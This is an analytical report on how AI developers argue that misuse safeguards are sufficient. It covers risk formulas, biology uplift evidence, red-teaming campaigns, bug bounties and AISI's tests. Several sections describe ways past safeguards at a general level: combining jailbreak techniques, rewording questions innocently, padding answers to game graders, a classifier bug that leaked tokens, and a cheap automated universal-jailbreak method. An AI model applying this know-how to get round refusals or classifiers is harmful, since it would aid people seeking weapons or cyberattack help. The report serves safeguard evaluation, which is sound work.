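Google DeepMind staff distinguish two kinds of misuse safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). An inability case rests on the model's lack of dangerous capability, which was the usual argument before 2025. Once a model has the capability, the case has to rest on the measures that keep attackers from using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* concerns this harder kind, and asks the developer to do five things:

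1. State the requirement. The developer turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Protection against theft of the weights is out of scope.
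3. Gather evidence, for example by red-teaming the whole system or its parts, running fixed sets of prompts, or attacking the model automatically. Outsiders should produce some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and publish a redacted version.

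The rewording in the first step changes what a developer has to prove. A developer can meet a requirement to ban misuse by publishing the ban and punishing offenders, but if it claims to prevent misuse, a single successful attack is evidence against that claim.

The last step is judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the AI Security Institute's summary gives no rule for doing this. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the institute's example safety case, lists a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for a given level of risk as the missing pieces.

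### The claims in the example safety case

The hypothetical developer has a model that could meaningfully help with large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer wants to show that the model does not raise the risk of some class of harm above a threshold T, which might be a number of expected deaths a year. To do so it has to establish three claims:

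- the model can raise that risk past T only by helping novices along one particular route;
- the risk along that route stays below T as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures;
- the safeguards stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is deployed.

The claim about novices and a single route excludes experts, governments and every other method of attack from the rest of the analysis. The only evidence for it is experts' interpretation of the dangerous-capability evaluations. If the model also helps trained biologists, the conclusion could be wrong even if all the later measurements are accurate.

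Most of the argument supports the claim that risk stays below T. The developer must be able to correct a deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach T, so its tests must give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead. This requires red-teamers to try to get answers to requests like those a real attacker would make, against safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones. The red-teamers must be more competent than the average novice, have at least the same resources and information, and be motivated to succeed. The model must also behave in the test as it does in use.

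Clymer and colleagues give concrete support for some of these conditions. The developer in their paper pays red-teamers large sums for evading the safeguards and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. For other conditions, including the choice of requests and the numbers in the risk calculation, they list "expert assessment" as the evidence. An advantage of this format is that reviewers can see which claims depend on the experts, but it doesn't make the experts' judgments more accurate.

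The safeguards in the example are refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on prompts and answers, account bans with reports to the police, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily retraining against newly found ones. Red-teamers face all of these at once except bans, because testers who kept losing their accounts would produce little data. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty based on how long a separate team needed to get a new account past the identity checks. This produces a curve for each tester showing how many harmful requests the model had answered after a given amount of effort.

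### From red-team time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert that effort into risk by treating safeguards as a delay. An attacker has some chance of success after a given time, safeguards make him take longer to reach the same chance, and fewer attackers persist that long. Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, including those who give up early. The developer works out R for a world without the model and again for the model with its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the deployment adds. (The printed formula for the world without the model contains the curve for the unguarded model, evidently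 by mistake, since the same box defines a separate curve for that case.)

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the success curve for attackers without the model. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide the curve for attackers using a model that answers everything, and red-team results are used to shift that curve to account for safeguards. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q a day needs r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards he needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past them. His chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards equals his chance after r/Q days without them.

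Suppose, in an invented example, that a project needs 180 answers at two a day, which takes about three months, and that evading the safeguards adds another three. How much that delay helps depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated this from past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters. Of the people who put a month into such an attack, he estimates that about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 4% for two years. Doubling the time from three months to six therefore halves the number of attackers who get that far. If the project took two years anyway, the same delay would remove only about one in nine of those who would otherwise have finished, so a red-team result that is reassuring for one threat can be nearly irrelevant for another.

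The calculation rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues write that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two that matter later are that the number of attempts each year is the same whether or not the model exists, and that attackers can use only a fixed number of answers a day.

The model can also estimate how long a developer would have to respond if its safeguards suddenly failed. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak then appears that nobody can fix. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that can restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The three months depend on those settings, and Clymer and colleagues caution that the approach fails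 when an attacker could do serious harm within days or with a handful of answers.

### An invented calculation

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the parts interact. Suppose ten serious attackers a year would succeed 1% of the time on their own and 5% of the time with the model's full help. A share p of them get past the safeguards, and the rest get nothing useful. The expected number of extra successes each year is

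10 × p × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 × p

If a fifth of the attackers get through, p is 0.2 and the model adds 0.08 successes a year, or about one every twelve years. If the developer has set a limit of 0.05 a year, p can be at most 0.125. The threat model and the limit together give the kind of pass mark that the frameworks lack, so the developer doesn't have to decide in the abstract how strong safeguards should be.

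Suppose red-teaming puts p at 0.1, so the model passes with 0.04 extra successes a year. Then someone posts a universal jailbreak on a public forum. Attackers no longer need any jailbreaking skill because they can copy the text, and p rises to perhaps 0.9. If nothing else changed, the model would add 0.36 successes a year, about seven times the limit.

The harm from the jailbreak depends on how long it works. If attackers benefit in proportion to the days it is available, the average of p over the year has to stay at or below 0.125. That allows about eleven days of exposure, so a jailbreak fixed within a week would stay within the limit.

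Attackers might instead save up answers to use later. If each attempt lasts six months, about five of the ten attackers are at work on any given day. A jailbreak that worked for a single day could give those five all the answers they need, raising the expected number of extra successes from 0.04 to 0.2. The assumption that attackers can use only a limited number of answers a day excludes this case. That assumption is reasonable when each answer depends on how the last experiment went, but doubtful when attackers know their questions in advance.

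### The evidence on uplift

The calculation assumed that full help makes a novice five times as likely to succeed. The best public test of such a figure is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which ran from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

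The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

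With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer, but weak evidence against a twofold one.

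The trial is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a current model. Most of the models in it predate GPT-5, which arrived only in August, and developers have released several generations since. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which later models may get right. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models connected to laboratory tools.

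Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between the two studies suggests that the laboratory novices' main problem was not a lack of knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that they needed to see how to do things.

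Whether this gap persists matters because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances at each stage, so help with information multiplies the total. The absolute increase stays small while some physical stage remains very unlikely to succeed. But gains compound across stages, so if AI made each of four stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about four times as likely to succeed. The trial also left out stages such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Laboratory automation and mail-order DNA synthesis could turn some physical obstacles into questions that a model can answer.

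Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, five times the true figure. After seeing the result, forecasters expected a repeat with newer models to find 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk. Part of the reason may be that the study's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would hardly affect.

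For a sufficiency argument, the trial mainly makes the required strength of the safeguards much less certain. The table gives the largest share of attackers that could get through in the invented example, with the same 0.05 limit and 1% chance of unaided success. The columns use the trial's central estimate, the top of its interval, and the fivefold figure assumed above. Applying a ratio for single laboratory tasks to a whole attack is crude, for the reasons just given.

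| Attackers a year | AI raises success 1.42-fold | 2.62-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no safeguards needed | no safeguards needed | no safeguards needed |
| 10 | no safeguards needed | 0.31 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.0125 |

### How many people would try

The number of attackers matters as much as the uplift, but there is weaker evidence about it. Righetti modeled attacks by lone individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities, from the number of people with relevant education and money to the deaths an epidemic would cause. He rates the evidence on how many people would try as weak, because experts disagree and the useful data may be secret.

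His central estimates are about 0.3 people a year per million biology PhDs, 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people with enough money. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives a total of between two and three people a year worldwide who would spend at least a month on it. About three-quarters of them are in the least qualified group because it is the largest, so small errors in its tiny rate can change the total substantially.

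In Righetti's scenario with more capable AI, the rate of attempts doubles for everyone without a PhD, whereas Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose the AI model's reputation brought ten more attackers into the invented example. Even if the safeguards kept all of them from getting help, they would still succeed 1% of the time by other means, adding 0.1 successes a year, which is twice the limit. That is probably too pessimistic, since many people drawn in by the AI model would give up once it refused them. But red-teaming cannot show how many people would start, because it measures only what happens to attackers who have already started.

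*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cyberattacks. In its tentative results, AI increased the risk from seven of nine kinds of attack. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none dominated.

### Safeguards that fail together

The share of attackers who get through is the only quantity a developer can measure fairly directly, but developers can easily get it wrong if they measure each safeguard separately. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting defence in depth, but how much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

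Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusal training and a classifier would each let 30% of attackers through if used alone. If their failures are unrelated, 9% of attackers get past both, and the model in the earlier example adds 0.036 successes a year. If the same attackers beat both layers, 30% get through and the model adds 0.12 successes a year, more than twice the limit. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

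The model and its classifiers are likely to miss some of the same attacks. A person skilled enough to disguise a question from the model is probably also good at disguising it from a classifier. In the example safety case, the developer also adds every discovered jailbreak to the training data of both. This makes both stronger against known attacks, but neither is trained on kinds of attack that nobody has reported.

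Teams can account for overlap between safeguard layers by testing them together. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, notes that combined tests can expose weaknesses in parts that work correctly on their own. Separate tests are still useful for finding which part is weak. Clymer and colleagues' main test captures much of the overlap because red-teamers face the refusals and classifiers at the same time. Their handling of bans helps too, since a tester whose jailbreak rarely triggers a classifier also collects few time penalties.

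### What remains, and who accepts it

Once the developer has estimated each part of the calculation, it has to state the residual risk. In the invented example, it might believe that there are 3 to 30 attackers a year, that full help raises their chance of success by 0.4 to 4 percentage points, and that 5% to 30% of them get past the safeguards. Multiplying the low values gives 0.0006 extra successes a year, and multiplying the high values gives 0.36. The limit of 0.05 lies well inside that range.

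The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, so risk modellers usually draw random values from each range many times and look at the spread of the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure, with experts estimating how far a given test score should change each input. Righetti did something similar for epidemics. He estimated that, without further safeguards, AI able to coach novices in the laboratory and in planning an attack would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%. A developer with a 2% limit would be within it on the central estimate but exceed it on the upper one, so it would have to decide in advance which estimate to use. Clymer and colleagues favour cautious estimates, but admit that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

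Safety engineers have a different complaint. British nuclear regulators have relied on safety cases since 1965, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers borrowed the name without most of the practice. They think a safety case should begin with design and record how each decision reduced the risk, whereas AI developers tend to finish a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to release. They fear "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier made a related objection, that writing safety cases is bad for a developer's thinking and the effort should go into gathering evidence.

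This criticism applies only in part to the example safety case, which requires testing throughout deployment and whose red-team results could block the release. But the case starts from a finished model that already has the dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues mention removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix, and doubt how well it works. Whether safety cases suit AI at all is still disputed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this an open question because the technology changes so fast, and adds that developers have little guidance on how to use risk estimates in a safety case.

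British safety law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", instead of relying on a single limit. They may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI. In the invented example, a developer that had reduced p to 0.12 would be adding 0.048 successes a year, just inside its limit, and could release the model. Under the British principle, it would first have to make any cheap classifier improvement that would halve p.

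## Red-teaming the safeguards

The risk calculation depends on how many attackers get past the safeguards, which developers estimate by red-teaming. The methods for testing safeguards are younger and less settled than those for measuring what models can do. Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that enormous effort goes into measuring model capabilities and essentially none into measuring whether guardrails hold. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic alone has reported thousands of hours of safeguard testing.

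### Testing safeguards and testing capability

In a capability evaluation, testers use a helpful-only model without the protections, so they mainly need to know what a good answer looks like. In a safeguard test, they leave the refusal training, the classifiers and sometimes the account checks in place, and measure how much dangerous help an outsider can extract. Red-teamers have to get past a system that other engineers built to stop them, and when an attempt fails, they often learn only that it failed.

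Capability tests and safeguard tests both understate risk when the tester is weak, because poor prompts fail to draw out what the model knows and unimaginative attacks miss ways around its safeguards. The company running the tests usually hopes to release the model, so a weak tester also gives it the result it prefers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) measured how much the results of jailbreak testing depend on the tester. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations of them and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations qualified (6%),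 compared with 385 of the hand-picked ones (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%, so random testing alone would have underestimated the red-teamer's success rate by a factor of about 25. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Setting up a campaign

A red-teaming campaign starts from the attacker profile in the threat model, which determines how skilled the red-teamers need to be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic recruited people to attack the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic recruited through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers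 and motivated newcomers. Only about 183 of them were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

Next the developer decides what access the testers get. Anthropic told its testers how the system was built. After their first submission, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. Real novices get no such help and cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one, so this help made the test harder for the safeguards than real use would be. In other ways the test was easier on the safeguards, because it covered only a chatbot answering preset questions. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testing a model as attackers would use it, which for cyberattacks means as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

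Testers should also attack the deployed system, including all the software around the classifier. One report to Anthropic at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had in fact flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) after each flag. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

The time testers spend on red-teaming is hard to measure because they come and go. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of fixed length and counted the blocks in which each person was active. They then calibrated the count against a survey, paying $50 per response and telling people that the hours they reported would not affect their pay. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it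 relies on what people remembered or chose to say.

Target questions represent everything an attacker would need to ask. Because hundreds of outsiders would see them, Anthropic chose ten questions about CBRN weapons whose answers were not themselves hazardous. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a developer could make its safeguards look stronger or weaker by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. Timm and colleagues used 72 questions in each domain. For half of them, two subject experts checked that the question made scientific sense and that no innocent rewording would make it harmless.

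### Grading the answers

Evaluators then have to decide which answers count as successes. A jailbroken model may agree to help but give vague or wrong instructions, so evaluators usually compare its answers with those of the helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues had the helpful-only model answer each question and listed the key facts in its answers. A second model then scored the answers testers obtained against that list. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an average helpful-only answer.

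The best-scoring testers mostly exploited this grading. Some reworded the questions until they sounded innocent, and others got answers so long that they picked up points by sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. That is probably right for the long answers, but it is less clear for the reworded questions, because an attacker can still get the facts he needs by asking innocently. Sharma and colleagues concede that their scoring had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information someone could act on.

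Graders also make ordinary mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared three automated graders, which all had to pass an answer before it counted, with human labels on 600 responses. The graders passed 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. A biology jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

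Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak against any of the four models, possibly in part because of grading errors. Those errors can't be the whole reason, because ten hand-picked combinations passed the bar against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not affect how the models compare. That is plausible, but a developer checking its own safeguards against a fixed bar needs the absolute figure to be right.

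The quality of the answers also matters, because bypassing safeguards can make a model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It got 74% right in normal use, but 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks. A grader that checked only whether the model complied would have scored all three conditions the same. Developers cannot count on this loss, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated attack got 92 to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on three Claude models, and reduced the models' capability by less than 5%.

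### Effort per success

Testers should report the effort needed per success, which they have measured in hours, attempts and money. Estimates in money depend heavily on how the imagined attacker behaves. Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search with their toolkit would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a more detailed calculation for each domain, an attacker who fully tested every candidate paid roughly five to eleven times as much as one who tried each candidate on a few requests before paying for a full test. Timm and colleagues describe their figures as a way to compare models, not an actual price for attackers without their tools.

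The hours needed to find a jailbreak are easier to connect to the risk calculation, which treats safeguards as a delay. But attackers mostly need to find a universal jailbreak only once, so a ten-hour search would deter almost nobody from a six-month project. The safeguards still help if few attackers have the skill to find one, or if searching gets them banned. The number of hours is therefore of little use unless the developer explains who did the testing.

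### Anthropic's first classifier study

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A helpful-only model used the list to generate thousands of examples of each, which the team then translated, paraphrased and disguised to add variety. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop it partway through. If the company's view of the threat changes, it can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

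The classifiers held up well in the bounty campaign. None of the 113 reports testers submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the helpful-only model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When graders required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, with a top prize of $15,000 per report.

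The system that withstood the attacks was unusable, though, because Anthropic had tuned it for robustness and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A classifier can always stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so a robustness figure is informative only alongside the false-refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, trained to block information about chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of artificially generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. But nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version. The strong evidence from human attackers and the low refusal rate come from two different systems, though a reader of the paper's abstract could easily assume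 they describe one.

The study also helps show how much each safeguard contributed. On a sample of the testers' prompts, the helpful-only model gave a passing answer only 16% of the time, because testers had often reworded the questions beyond recognition. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

Anthropic followed the invited campaign with a public challenge in February 2025. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that people found one fully successful attack on the classifiers in over 3,700 hours of red-teaming.

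### The 2026 successor

Anthropic later found weaknesses in this design through its own testing, and Cunningham and colleagues set out to fix them while using less compute. Their main change was to have one classifier judge each answer together with the question that prompted it. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter check that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to that classifier. In the final version, the lighter check is a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed that activity.

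Robustness was measured by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. An attack that got answers to all eight counted as universal.

| System | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
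|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about a thirtieth of the compute of the 2025 design and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare that rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The 0.073% in the first row is probably a fairer comparison, since they set that system's thresholds themselves, and the improvement over that rate is modest.

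The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments during the series. The final version may well be the strongest, as Cunningham and colleagues report, but we can't conclude from these numbers that it is twice or four times as strong.

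Effort per success also has two very different values here. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. The larger figure estimates the total effort a mixed crowd needs for one success. The smaller one is the time one skilled or lucky person took, and it is biased downwards because it leaves out everyone who spent 30 hours and failed. If the main concern is a few capable attackers, the calculation should use a figure nearer the smaller one.

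### When nobody finds a jailbreak

Developers would most like to report that testers found nothing. Suppose that testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in N hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λN)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, their chance of finding none in N hours falls to 5% when λN is about 3. So after N hours without a find, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N, at 95% confidence. For the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first campaign, that is one universal jailbreak in about 1,600 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers spending 40 hours each would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one, and whoever found it could give it to the rest.

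Even this bound is too optimistic, because testers' hours are not interchangeable. If the 183 active testers did nearly all the work, they averaged about 26 hours each. A jailbreak that one person can find only after 100 hours of continuous work would hardly ever turn up in such a campaign, however many people took part. Such jailbreaks exist, since the only universal attack in the second row of the table above took one person 100 hours to find.

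In the same paper, bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. That result was misleading, because Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Random testing has a similar limit. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the same reasoning up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations, or roughly 300,000, could still work. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it by random search would cost at least $14,200. This bound applies only to their search method, which excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI warns in its public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a clean result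 "is not a certificate of safety".

Adaptive attacks have drawn harmful answers from the same model, at least on an easier test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fable 5 gave 620 answers that at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed were harmful. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because the campaign counted single harmful answers on any subject, whereas FAR.AI looked for one method that would work on most requests in a weapons or cyber domain. Summarizing either study as "Fable 5 was jailbroken" or "Fable 5 was not jailbroken" would be misleading.

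As of early 2026, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. So when a company reports that testers found none, the most likely explanation is that one exists and would have taken longer to find. The hours the testers spent are still useful as a rough minimum for how long attackers like them would need.

### What bounties add

A bounty reaches people the company would not have thought to hire, and it can continue after release, when new techniques appear. It also gives testers a reason to look for a jailbreak that works, because reporting a possible weakness earns them little.

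OpenAI offers prizes to people who can get past its biological safeguards. In July 2025 it opened the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) to people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme private and ongoing and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

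An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the prize was too small to attract the best testers. Suppose a skilled tester expects to need 100 hours and thinks he has a one-in-five chance of being the first to succeed. His expected winnings from a $25,000 prize are then $5,000, or $50 an hour, and he may have better-paid work. The number of active participants and the hours they spent would help to show whether the safeguards were seriously tested, as Anthropic's published figures do for its 2025 campaign.

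The winning conditions can also be stricter than an attacker's needs, since an attacker can use several prompts and doesn't have to start from a clean chat. Under the 2025 rules, a team that needed several prompts could still win a smaller fixed prize, so OpenAI had a good chance of hearing about its attack. The 2026 summary mentions only discretionary awards for partial wins, which makes teams less likely to report them.

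OpenAI vets applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. These precautions are reasonable for questions about biological weapons, but they keep out some talented people and stop outsiders from learning what the participants found. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak will not report it, whatever the reward.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

AISI's red team has attacked the products of most leading developers for more than two years, so its figures are the best available record of how safeguards have changed over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts broke the older system's biological safeguards in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took them more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects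 that a novice would need far longer.

| What AISI compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Xander Davies, who leads the team, gave the rounded figures in the lower two rows in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that the time depends on what the attackers already know. The ten-minute result is partly due to a developer failing to block a known attack, while the seven-hour result includes the time to invent a new one.

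AISI attributes the progress to the work companies put into their defences. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't assume that safeguards which were adequate for one model will improve with the next. Protection is also uneven. Companies concentrate their defences on biology, and even within protected categories AISI found requests that models answered without a jailbreak. Models with published weights remain much easier to attack.

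The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, describes AISI's team getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That is much longer than the ten minutes for non-biological requests in 2025, so companies may have extended their stronger protections to cyber misuse. But the report doesn't specify how detailed the tips were or whether the attack worked across many requests, so the two times may not be comparable.

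### Automated attacks

In February 2026 AISI published a fully automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. It broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330, using 660,000 queries, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210, using 800,000. Against Anthropic's system, the average score on harmful questions not used to develop the attack rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the testers added some basic prompting. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score reached 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the universal-jailbreak standard in its bounty, and that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had succeeded under these conditions.

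These prices leave out most of what the attack required, so they are less alarming than they look beside the thousands of human hours that the classifiers had withstood. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The attack also ran on accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account that triggered the classifiers so many times would probably have been banned. AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who would struggle to meet these requirements.

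The figures should change how a developer thinks about red-team hours. Finding a jailbreak by hand takes about the same effort each time, so a safeguard twice as strong takes roughly twice the effort to break. An automated method is expensive to develop once but cheap to use afterwards. If such a tool became public, what an attacker needs for each success could suddenly drop from weeks of expert work to a few hundred dollars, even if the safeguards hadn't changed. AISI withheld parts of its algorithm and the attack texts for this reason, and told both companies before publishing.

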